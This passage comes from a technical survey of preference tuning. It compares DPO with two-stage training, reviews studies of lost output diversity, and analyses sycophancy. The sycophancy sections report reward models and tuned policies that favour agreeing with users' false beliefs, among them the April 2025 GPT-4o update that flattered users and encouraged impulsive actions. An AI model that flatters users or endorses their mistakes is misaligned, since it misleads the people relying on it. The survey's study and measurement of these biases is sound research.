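Values of c around 20 are ordinary for whole responses, because an average difference of 0.2 nats per token adds up to 20 over 100 tokens. Training also slows before it reaches the required loss, because each DPO update weights a pair by one minus the implied preference probability. That weight starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.12 by the time a pair with c = 20 is about to change order. If fewer than 88% of judges prefer the better response, even the exact optimum leaves such a pair in the wrong order.

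Experiments are consistent with this analysis. Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on HH-RLHF. In the Pythia run they show in detail, fewer than 10% of the initially misranked pairs had become correctly ranked by the time validation loss was lowest. The loss fell mainly because the policy widened the gap between the two responses in pairs it already ranked correctly.

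Higher ranking accuracy isn't necessarily better for users, however. During the training of Pythia 2.8B, ranking accuracy and win rate, as judged by GPT-4, rose together at first, but later the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising. The recorded responses are a tiny share of what a policy can say, and training can correct their order while making the text the policy generates worse. Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. A DPO-tuned policy can also generate better answers, as in the rise from 54.1 to 60.3 that Malik and colleagues later reported, so low ranking accuracy alone doesn't mean that tuning has failed.

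### DPO against two-stage training

With unlimited data and no limits on the networks, DPO and two-stage training reach the same policy. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compare the two methods when the reward model can't express the true reward or the policy network can't express the ideal policy. They assume Bradley-Terry judges and measure success by the true reward minus the KL penalty.

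| Reward model can express the true reward | Policy network can express the ideal policy | Result with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both methods are optimal |
| Yes | No | Two-stage training finds the best available policy, and DPO can do worse |
| No | Yes | DPO is optimal, and two-stage training can do worse |
| No | No | Either can win, except that they tie if the two networks have equivalent limits |

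In the second row, two-stage training first learns the true reward and then looks for the available policy with the best value under it. DPO instead looks for the available policy whose implicit reward best predicts the judges' choices, which can be a different policy. This happened in the earlier example from Gopalan and colleagues, where DPO lowered the average reward. In the third row, two-stage training loses information when it fits the reward, a step that DPO skips. This can matter when developers use a small reward model for a large policy, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and a 175-billion-parameter policy.

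The tie in the last row occurs when every reward the reward model can express is also the implicit reward of some available policy. Both methods then fit the same set of rewards to the same comparisons. *Online DPO*, which collects new comparisons from the current policy during training, can beat both in that case because it fits the reward on outputs the policy now produces. But it can't always remove the disadvantage in the second row.

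Shi and colleagues argue that the second row is more common in practice than the third, because an ideal policy is often more complicated than the reward that defines it. A language model writes one token at a time, so to choose the first token well, it must account for the rewards of all possible continuations, weighted by their probability under the base policy. A reward model can score the complete response directly.

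The same difference affects how much data each method needs. In an artificial task with two-token responses, the true reward for the first token depends on only k of d features. Reward learning can use this sparsity, so its error after n comparisons is at most of order √(k log d / n). The ideal policy depends on both this reward and the base policy, whose behaviour may involve all d features, so DPO's error is at least of order d/n.

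At these rates, two-stage training has the advantage only while data are scarce, since 1/n eventually shrinks faster than 1/√n. With d = 1,000 and k = 5, and ignoring constants, the two rates cross at about 29,000 comparisons. Two-stage training keeps its advantage at any n if the reward is fitted by another method, whose error is of order k log d / n, but that method is much harder to compute.

Experiments with the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 Large broadly support the theory. An existing GPT-2 model served as the true reward, so a larger reward model trained to recognise harmless text wasn't necessary. The researchers limited the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. The results matched the theory when they limited only one. When they limited both, a gap appeared, which they attribute to the reward model being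 too weak. These tests used online DPO. When the reward model was strong, two-stage training used the true reward itself, so those tests leave out the errors that come from learning a reward from limited comparisons. In a separate test with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, an explicit reward model predicted preferences better than DPO's implicit reward did, especially when data were scarce.

Experiments with larger models provide only modest evidence for the same conclusion. Malik and colleagues' best PPO policy outperformed the comparable DPO policy, but they chose it from many runs, and PPO with most of the other good reward models only matched DPO.

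## Observed loss of variety in tuned models

Tuned language models often give much the same answer each time someone repeats an open-ended prompt. The exponential tilt predicts this at high λ, but models can also lose variety before anyone optimises a reward.

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024) gave an early measurement of this loss. According to the summary in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026), RLHF reduced the variety of summaries, both among answers to one prompt and across prompts, but made no meaningful difference to variety on instruction following. Later studies have found losses on many more tasks, and that much of the loss can occur before preference tuning starts.

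### Repetition within and between finished models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 26,000 open-ended queries from chatbot logs and tested more than 70 models on 100 of them, with each model answering each query 50 times. They converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and averaged the cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical texts, over all pairs of answers. The average exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. A sampling method designed to increase variety still left 61% of pairs above 0.8.

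Random pairs from the whole pool had similarities of 0.1 to 0.2, but most of these pairs were responses to different queries, so this range gives only a rough sense of scale. A better baseline would be the similarity between 50 people's answers to the same query.

Different models also produced similar outputs, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, the results formed two clusters, one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. Separately trained models would converge under the tilt only if their base policies or rewards were already alike, so the tilt alone doesn't explain this similarity. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data or training on other models' outputs as possible causes, but they didn't test for causes.

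A simpler measure is the *collision probability* of names in fiction, the chance that two randomly chosen characters share a name. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) found an average of 7.3% across 20 models, the rate expected when drawing at random from about 14 equally common names.

### How reward models score equally good answers

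Jiang and colleagues also collected 31,250 human judgements, made up of 18,750 ratings of single answers and 12,500 comparisons of pairs. Twenty-five people judged each item, and they often disagreed. The researchers compared the human averages with scores from six leading reward models and four AI judges. The correlations were much weaker among answers that people rated about equally good, and among those that divided people most.

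Part of that fall is unavoidable. Suppose the standard deviations are 0.5 for true quality, 0.5 for the reward model's error, and 0.2 for the error in the average human rating. The correlation between the reward model's scores and the human averages is then 0.66. Among answers whose true quality has a standard deviation of only 0.2, the correlation drops to 0.26, although the reward model is as accurate as before.

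How strongly the tilt favors one of two answers that people like equally depends on the size of the gap between their reward scores. Jiang and colleagues argue that reward models give such answers diverging scores, but their evidence is a correlation, which doesn't measure how large the gaps are. The RewardBench 2 questions with several correct answers come closer to measuring this.

### Which stage of training removes the variety

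The measurements of repetition and of names compare only finished models, so they can't show when the variety disappeared. Three other studies compare checkpoints of Olmo, a family of open models whose developers publish one after each stage of tuning. The stages are supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example answers, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards.

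Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, drew 16 answers per prompt from Olmo 3 models on 15 tasks. They measured the average embedding distance (one minus cosine similarity) between answers. The Think models learned from the worked answers of two teacher models. The Instruct models started from the Think model after SFT and were then trained on answers from more sources.

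Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, studied OLMo 2 with a *surprise score*. A separate language model reads ten answers to the same prompt, one after another. The score is the number of bits per byte it needs to predict the last answer, multiplied by a factor that penalises incoherent text. If the answers repeat one another, the last is easy to predict and the score is low.

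In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked OLMo 2 models to draw from stated distributions, such as A 70% of the time and B 30%. They measured the mismatch by *total variation distance*, the share of probability that would have to move to turn the model's distribution into the target.

| Model and measure | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
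|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think, embedding distance (% of base) | 100 | 38 | 34 | 38 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, embedding distance (% of base) | 100 | 62 | 39 | 34 |
| OLMo 2, surprise score | 0.481 | 0.329 | 0.286 | 0.281 |
| OLMo 2, distance from the stated distribution | 0.236 | 0.321 | 0.411 | 0.442 |

SFT removed most of the variety in the Think models and left little for DPO to remove. Retraining on broader data then raised variety from 38% to 62% of the base level in the Instruct models, and DPO removed much of that gain. How much variety preference tuning removes therefore depends on how much remains after SFT.

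SFT's share of the loss also depends on the measure. The last two rows cover the same family of models, but SFT accounts for about three quarters of the fall in the surprise score and only about two fifths of the rise in sampling error. Khoriaty and colleagues report a p-value of 1.0 for the DPO step on the prompts shown here, although they describe the fall as significant. The p-value is almost certainly a mistake, because the average fall was 0.675 standard deviations over 150 prompts.

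Outputs can become more similar in content even as their wording becomes more varied. Karouzos and colleagues also counted distinct short runs of words, relative to the number expected by chance. On story prompts, this measure rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the final Think model, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. When the researchers compared only correct answers, 83% of the fall in variety remained on instructions with checkable constraints, 57% to 64% on mathematics, 38% on one programming benchmark and less than 10% on another. An AI judge also preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. But repetition among correct answers also makes sampling several answers less useful. Taking the most common of 16 answers to school mathematics problems raised the base model's accuracy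 by 24 percentage points and the Think model's by only 0.4, though the Think model also had much less room to improve.

Models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model kept 93% of its variety. Their training had no KL penalty, so a penalty did not preserve it. These models solved only 50% to 61% of the school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think. In the earlier account of gradient ascent, most of the concentration happens once nearly all answers are correct, so these models may have kept their variety partly because training stopped well before that point.

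### Stating a distribution without sampling from it

Jang and colleagues ran their most detailed tests on GPT-4o. When they asked it to choose uniformly among the numbers 1 to 5, it gave the same answer in 94.3% of calls. For each of five other stated distributions, one answer made up at least 98% of responses. The share of the most common answer varied more when they asked for a random choice with no other context. It was 97% for a number from 1 to 10 (7), 78% for a number from 1 to 100 (42), and 47% for a letter (G).

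Raising the sampling temperature, which divides every log-odds by the same number, can't restore the lost variety. On some targets, the log-odds between the two most likely answers exceeded 14 nats, whereas a 70/30 split corresponds to 0.85. Reaching that split would require a temperature of about 17, and the service allows at most 2.

The same researchers compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Average distance from the target rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral 7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5 7B. Mistral's published training recipe has no RLHF stage, so reward optimisation isn't necessary for the failure. Further training isn't enough to cause it either, since a version of Qwen2.5 with much more training on code and other non-instruction text scored 0.168. The base models also failed, each on two of the five targets.

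GPT-4o described the target distributions much more accurately than it sampled from them, with an average distance from the target of 0.03 for its descriptions and 0.52 for its samples. This is weak evidence that the model knew the distributions, because the prompt stated them and the model could copy them. A test on 100 survey questions is more convincing, because the model had to supply the percentages itself. Its descriptions were 0.22 from the actual results, while the answers it gave in the role of 100 different respondents were 0.46 away.

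Rewards that score one response at a time give a model little incentive to sample answers with the right probabilities. If the model is asked to flip a coin, a judge who sees a single flip has no reason to prefer heads to tails. When both answers get the same reward, the exact reward-tilted policy keeps the base policy's odds, even if those odds are wrong. To correct them, the reward has to depend on how often the model gives each answer.

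Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, built such a reward in September. Their training algorithm draws a group of responses to one prompt and reinforces those that earn more than the group's average. Giving the whole group one score would therefore teach the model nothing, since no response would be above average. They instead reward each response by

2 × (target probability of its outcome − share of the other responses with the same outcome).

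Suppose the target is a fair coin and a group of 64 samples contains 48 heads and 16 tails. Each head gets a reward of 2 × (0.5 − 47/63) = −0.49 and each tail gets 2 × (0.5 − 15/63) = 0.52, so training makes tails more likely. The expected update, before the algorithm subtracts the group average, reduces the sum of squared differences between the model's probabilities and the target's.

Researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and measured how much further its samples were from the target distribution than a perfect sampler's would be. This excess distance fell by 79% on most of the training distributions and by 36% on families of distributions the model hadn't seen. General test scores hardly changed. Training the model directly on the target probabilities did about as well on the unseen families, but cut its score for following instructions from 51% to 28%.

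The repair is incomplete even in simple cases. For a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time, it lowered the probability of heads from 68% to 4%, which is still eight times the correct value. The method also needs a finite list of outcomes and a known target, so it can't yet be applied to stories or advice.

### Preferences that the candidates cannot reveal

A narrow range of outputs also affects later preference data, because judges usually compare responses that developers have sampled from existing models. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in five countries about everyday chatbot prompts. Each person chose among a default response from Llama 3.3 70B and three responses selected to express contrasting values. These values varied on two scales, one from traditional to secular and the other from an emphasis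 on security ("survival" values) to self-expression.

People in every country differed widely on both scales. In English, nearly all of the 21 finished models fell at the secular and self-expressive ends of the same scales, in a region that contained only 41% of people's scores. The 41% excludes every case where someone chose the default response, and existing models may already have suited people in those cases. Each person's position also rests on only about seven choices per scale, so some of the spread among people is noise.

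Only 15% of sets of four independently sampled candidate responses included a traditional response, and 30% included a survival response. When the researchers asked a model to write four responses with diverse values in a single output, these shares rose to 60% and 53%. The models could produce the missing responses but rarely did so when writing one at a time, much as GPT-4o could describe a distribution it didn't sample from.

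Zhang and colleagues tested what can be learned from each kind of candidate. They used prompts from PRISM and had GPT-4o, as a stand-in for people who hold a given value, pick the response closest to that value. They then tuned Llama models on these choices. With independently sampled candidates, the tuned models expressed the value more strongly than the originals about half of the time, as chance would predict. Drawing the candidates from 21 different models didn't solve the problem. With candidates written together, the rate was 70% to 90%. The exact rates are uncertain because GPT-4o both labelled the choices and judged the results, but it did so for every kind of candidate, so this can't easily explain the difference.

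This is a practical case of the low connectivity described earlier. Comparing two secular responses gives almost no information about how someone would rate a traditional one, however many people judge them. To address this, the researchers released the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people. Most of the candidate responses were written together. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so the dataset can also show how opinion divides on a single prompt.

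### Rival causes

The content of the SFT data is the best-supported cause of the lost variety, because retraining the Think model on broader data restored some of it. The two datasets also differed in their tasks and format, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of content. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite more direct evidence from Hamilton and Mimno, who traced a recurring story about a character called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's tuning data.

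SFT doesn't necessarily reduce the variety of a model's outputs. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models on people's survey answers and compared their collision probabilities (the chance that two answers to the same question match) with the human rate. Three of the models began with median rates 1.6 to 2.9 times the human rate. With enough data, all four came close to the human rate. On programming problems, some models began with more variety than the human solutions and others with less, and fine-tuning moved both groups towards the human level.

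Too little data can narrow a model even without a bias towards any answer. If we estimate a fair coin's probabilities from n flips, the average collision probability of the estimates is 0.5 + 0.5/n. With two flips it is 0.75 instead of 0.5, because half the time both flips agree and the estimate allows only one outcome. More data removes this error, but it would not remove the narrowing from an exact tilt at high λ, because that narrowing is part of the objective.

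Chat templates, the fixed markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply, also reduce variety of meaning and topic in instruction-tuned models, according to *The Price of Format* (2025). *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) removed the templates and repeated the request for metaphors about time, and fourteen models then also compared time to a mirror, an architect and a currency. In the stage comparison by Khoriaty and colleagues, the base model answered without a template while the tuned models used theirs, so the drop at SFT may partly reflect the change of format.

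But templates can't be the whole cause. Jang and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and added the weight changes from instruction tuning to a Qwen base model in four equal steps. Distance from the target rose from 0.198 with none of the changes to 0.459 with all of them. The template may work partly as a cue for behaviour learned during tuning.

The evidence on preference data and the tilt is less direct. The preference for typical text measured in *Verbalized Sampling* would narrow outputs at the DPO stage, and variety did usually fall there. But none of the three stage comparisons varied the preference data or λ while keeping the starting model fixed, so they can't separate a bias in the judges' choices from the tilt exaggerating an accurate reward. The log-odds formula implies that, with the SFT model and reward held fixed, doubling λ should double the change in log-odds between any two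 responses. This prediction is more specific than a general loss of variety, and testing it would show how much of the loss at this stage comes from the tilt.

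## Sycophancy: from biased comparisons to more agreement

Researchers have studied sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's mistaken belief, at every step of preference tuning: in judges' choices, in reward models' scores and in tuned policies. This makes it a good case for testing whether a bias in the comparisons changes behaviour as the theory of the tilt predicts.

### Whether judges favour agreement

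Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF for 23 features, such as whether a response was truthful or matched the user's beliefs. They then fitted a Bradley-Terry model whose score was a weighted sum of these features. It predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data.

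Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of a judge's choice, although judges also favoured truthful responses. No feature changed the probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. But a preference of 56% corresponds to a score difference of 0.24, which a tilt at λ = 10 turns into odds of 11 to 1.

Agreement is a fault only when the user is wrong. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader to rate how much each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was sound. The gap in the table is the share of pairs in which judges chose the response that agreed more with the user, minus the share in which they chose the one that agreed less.

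| Dataset | Chose the more agreeable | Chose the less agreeable | Gap | Gap on valid factual claims | Gap on invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, the preference for agreement is much stronger on valid factual claims than on invalid moral ones, so the preference Sharma and colleagues found was probably partly due to judges rewarding correct responses. Chatbot Arena shows the opposite pattern. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that rewarding agreement can do harm even when the claim is valid, because a reward model trained on many valid claims may learn to reward agreement in general.

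Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, since that person may believe the prompt's mistaken claim. Chatbot Arena collects its judgments this way, and its large gap on invalid moral claims fits the conjecture. But the three datasets also differ in their responses, annotators and instructions, so the comparison is weak evidence.

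Preference models show the bias too. Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts around 266 common misconceptions and scored the answers with the preference model used to train Claude 2. It scored a sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. The researchers deliberately made the test severe by using a related preference model to pick each sycophantic answer from 4,096 candidates. Crowd-workers who couldn't look anything up also usually preferred the correction with an explanation, but less reliably on harder misconceptions.

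Newer reward models still reward sycophancy. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on questions that each model got right when the user expressed no opinion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favored that answer on 24% to 63% of these questions. The rate was 31% for the model that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard and 58% for another model built on the same Llama base, so the base model alone doesn't determine the rate.

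### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. The company's first short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the update focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreement. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including those involving memory and fresher data, together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

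The explanation is plausible, because the contributions of different reward signals to the mean reward gap add up. Suppose that the primary signal puts agreement 0.5 below correction on average, and user feedback puts it 0.8 above. If feedback has 20% of the weight, the combined gap is −0.24, and a weak tilt reduces agreement. If it has 50%, the gap is +0.15, and a weak tilt increases agreement. (These numbers are invented, and OpenAI published none.)

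However, this is a developer's report on its own product, not a controlled test. OpenAI changed several things at once and calls its explanation an "early assessment". It reports no versions trained with one change removed, which would show how much the new signal contributed, and no measurements of sycophancy before and after the update.

The account is more informative about why testing missed the problem. OpenAI did not test specifically for sycophancy before launch. In a trial, a small number of users liked the new model, and OpenAI launched it although some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. The trial's measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had gone into the reward. If users reward agreement, such a trial will favour the more sycophantic model.

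### From the judges' bias to the reward gap

Shapira and colleagues work out how a bias in comparisons enters the reward. They consider *mixed pairs*, in which one response agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. Each is a random draw from the base policy's responses of that kind. The judges' bias on a prompt is

B = average over mixed pairs of log [P(judges prefer agreement) / P(judges prefer correction)].

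Suppose that the preference probabilities are representable, the data are unlimited and the reward model can give every response any score. The fitted score difference for each pair then equals its log-odds, and averaging over mixed pairs gives

(mean reward of agreeing responses) − (mean reward of correcting responses) = B.

So the reward gap is positive exactly when B is positive (their Theorem 4). The result also holds for links other than the logistic, with the inverse link in place of the log-odds. By the earlier covariance result, if B is positive, a sufficiently weak tilt makes the policy agree more often on that prompt.

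B averages log-odds rather than wins, so agreeing responses can win most comparisons and still have a lower mean reward than correcting responses. In this example, all correcting responses have a score of 0.

| Kind of agreeing response | Share of agreeing responses | Chance of beating a correction | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant | 90% | 60% | 0.41 |
| Embarrassing | 10% | 1% | −4.60 |
| Average | | 54.1% | −0.09 |

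Agreeing responses win 54% of the comparisons, but in rare cases the odds against them are so long that their average log-odds is negative. Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen at any win rate below 100%. At high win rates, though, the odds in those rare cases have to be extreme. If 95% of agreeing responses beat corrections 95% of the time, the remaining 5% would have to lose at odds of about 10^24 to 1 for the average to be negative. In practice, the exception matters when the win rate is fairly close to 50%.

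Even then, a negative mean gap gives little protection against increased agreement. If half of the base policy's responses agree with the user, the tilt in this example reduces agreement only for λ below about 0.1. It raises agreement to 57% at λ = 1 and 98% at λ = 10, because the pleasant responses have the highest scores. Best-of-2 raises it to 70%. The win rate gets the sign of the mean gap wrong, but at any substantial tilt strength it predicts the direction of change in agreement better than the mean gap does.

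Theorem 5 covers preferences that no Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce. Let ε be the average absolute error of the fitted preference probabilities on mixed pairs, and suppose that all the true and fitted probabilities on these pairs lie between δ and 1 − δ. Then

reward gap ≥ B − ε / (δ(1 − δ)).

The gap is therefore positive whenever B exceeds the last term. With an average error of 3 percentage points and δ = 0.1, B must exceed 0.33, which corresponds to a uniform 58% preference for agreement. The guarantee is useful only when judges are rarely close to unanimous, because if some probabilities are as extreme as 1% or 99%, δ falls to 0.01 and the threshold rises to 3.03, which corresponds to a uniform 95% preference.

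Some condition of this kind is necessary. In a counterexample with two agreeing and two correcting responses, B is 0.316 but the fitted reward gap is −0.066. The more common agreeing response beats the first correction 98% of the time, the first correction beats the second 94% of the time, and the second beats that agreeing response 64% of the time. The 98% result dominates the average log-odds, but no set of scores can reproduce this cycle.

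### Measuring the gap in reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement. They used question sets from Sharma and colleagues, in which a user suggests an answer or challenges the model with "Are you sure?". For each prompt, they instructed a language model to write 64 responses that supported the user's position and 64 that put factual accuracy first. Three open reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, then scored the responses.

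The mean gap favoured correction on most prompts and agreement on roughly 30% to 40%. The share favouring agreement was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

The researchers then sampled new responses from a different model, without telling it to agree or correct, and applied best-of-n. The share of selected responses that were sycophantic rose with n on prompts with a positive gap and fell on prompts with a negative gap. This partly follows from the setup, since the same reward defined the two groups and selected the responses. But it shows that a gap measured on one model's instructed responses can predict the effect of selecting among another model's uninstructed responses.

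The size of the gap is less certain. The instructions for agreement told the model not to admit that the user could be wrong, so the two sets probably differed in tone as well as in position. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models may have rewarded the encouraging style, and they didn't control for length or sentiment. Some prompts also involve no false belief. In one published example the user asks for the model's favourite colour, and in some of the listed prompts the user suggests the correct answer. If these prompts counted towards the 30% to 40%, the true rate of rewarding a mistake may be lower.

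The evidence on reinforcement learning is a single comparison, in which a PPO-tuned version of a Llama 3 model was more sycophantic than the version it started from. We can't tell from one pair of models whether the reward gap caused the difference.

Sharma and colleagues had earlier found that optimizing against the Claude 2 preference model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Best-of-n with up to 32 samples made the policy less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During reinforcement learning, however, the policy came to repeat such mistakes more often, and its feedback on a text more often echoed the user's opinion.

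Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a better-controlled test of whether a biased reward changes the policy. They trained Llama 3.2 3B by reinforcement learning with an AI judge and changed only the judge's grading instructions. For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, one run rewarded the value and another rewarded its opposite. They asked Claude Opus to write the instructions without mentioning sycophancy in their request, but the instructions for supportiveness rewarded responses that "validate their views".

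| Training steps | Extra inappropriate agreement when the judge rewards the value (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 |
| 250 | 1.07 |
| 500 | 1.66 |
| 1,000 | 2.95 |

After 1,000 steps, the difference was in the same direction for all 20 values, but it was small, with final average rates of 39.9% and 36.9%. The researchers had searched for values likely to make a judge favour sycophancy, whereas 20 randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. The experiment therefore shows that a biased reward can increase sycophancy, but not that typical rewards do. It also weakens a suggestion by Shapira and colleagues that explicit rules or AI feedback could avoid the bias of human judges, because written rules can introduce the same bias by accident.

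### How much preference tuning adds

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) argue that most sycophancy is present before preference tuning begins. They tested checkpoints of three open models on three kinds of sycophancy: giving up a correct answer under pressure, agreeing with a user's stated opinion, and validating users who ask for personal advice or avoiding criticism of them. The table gives sycophancy scores as percentages.

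| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up a correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 |
| | Olmo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 |
| Agreeing with an opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 |
| | Olmo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 |
| Personal advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 |
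| | Olmo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 |

Preference tuning raised the score in four of nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. The abstract instead emphasizes that models after SFT already had at least 92% of the score they had after preference tuning. That ratio understates the effect of preference tuning, because the base models' scores were already high. For Tülu 3 on opinions, the ratio is 92%, but preference tuning accounts for 7.2 of the 19.9 points gained since the base model, or 36%. It also doubled the odds of agreement. However, high starting scores can't explain why preference tuning lowered sycophancy in four cases.

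These results conflict with the common belief that preference tuning is the main cause of sycophancy. They are consistent with the theorems, under which the direction of change depends on the reward gap. If most prompts have a negative gap, as Shapira and colleagues measured, average sycophancy can easily fall. Yang and colleagues also found that the preferred responses in all three models' preference data matched an internal pattern linked to sycophancy more closely than the rejected ones did. So the preference data may slightly favour agreement without much affecting the final model.

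Preference tuning may also have contributed indirectly. Much of the SFT data came from larger models that had gone through preference tuning, and Yang and colleagues couldn't trace what those models passed on. The three models studied are also small. Their developers used DPO or a related method, so the study doesn't test reinforcement learning against a separate preference reward model.

### A minimal penalty on agreement

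Shapira and colleagues propose changing the reward so that tuning does not make the policy agree with false beliefs more often than the base policy does. Among all policies that meet this condition, they choose the one with the smallest KL divergence from the ordinary reward-tilted policy.

The solution keeps the tilt's relative probabilities within the agreeing responses and within the correcting ones, since changing them would only add divergence. It changes only the balance between the two groups, which a constant penalty c on agreement achieves. The penalty multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(−λc). The tilt multiplies them by m1/m0, where m1 and m0 are the average values of exp(λr) for agreeing and correcting responses under the base policy. The two factors cancel when

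c = (1/λ) log(m1/m0),

and if this number is negative, no penalty is necessary. This is Theorem 6.

In the earlier example of clumsy and charming agreement, the tilt at λ = 1 raises agreement from 50% to 70%. The moment ratio is 2.34, so the penalty is 0.85. The corrected policy gives 50% corrections, 43% charming agreement and 7% clumsy agreement. It is no more sycophantic than the base policy, but it still endorses the false belief half the time. Matching the base policy is a low standard if SFT has already made the model sycophantic. Reducing agreement to 10% would take a penalty of 3.05.

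The penalty needs a reliable detector of agreement during training, because the tilt will favour agreeing responses that the detector misses. If it misses 5% of them at random and developers set the penalty using its labels, agreement in the example rises to 83% at λ = 2, compared with 98% without a penalty and 50% with a perfect detector. Such errors are likely because agreement is often implicit. The penalty should also apply only when the user is wrong, so developers have to know which beliefs are false.

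Shapira and colleagues prove that their policy is the closest to the ordinary tilt, but they haven't tested whether it preserves more of the benefits of tuning than a cruder penalty. They cite experiments by Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-n. Those experiments support penalising agreement in general, but they don't show that the minimal penalty has the claimed advantage.

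### Other repairs

Fein and colleagues tried to remove agreement from the reward model by deleting the direction in its internal representation that corresponds to agreeing with the user. Whenever this reduced agreement with wrong suggestions, it also reduced agreement with correct ones or caused other losses. The same method worked reasonably well for length and expressions of uncertainty, which suggests that agreement is harder to separate from signs of a good answer.

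Another option is to give sycophancy its own coefficient in the reward, which makes the bias visible. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) does this with a reward fitted to scores on a written rubric. The coefficient was positive even though the judge had followed principles that discourage sycophancy. Developers can change such a coefficient directly or restrict its sign. But if the grader gives the more sycophantic of two responses the lower sycophancy score, even a large penalty can favour that response, so this method also depends on detecting sycophancy accurately.

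Correcting one bias may strengthen others. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that such corrections redirect optimisation towards other flaws in the reward, and notes that sycophancy and response length are statistically associated. A developer who penalises agreement should therefore check whether response length or unwarranted confidence has changed.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend starting with the comparisons, by using a more representative group of annotators and by checking and reweighting the data so that judges' preference for agreement isn't concentrated on claims that need correcting. This addresses the bias before any reward model learns it, but someone still has to decide which claims are false. The researchers examined the labels but did not train a model on rebalanced data, so the effect on a tuned policy is unknown.
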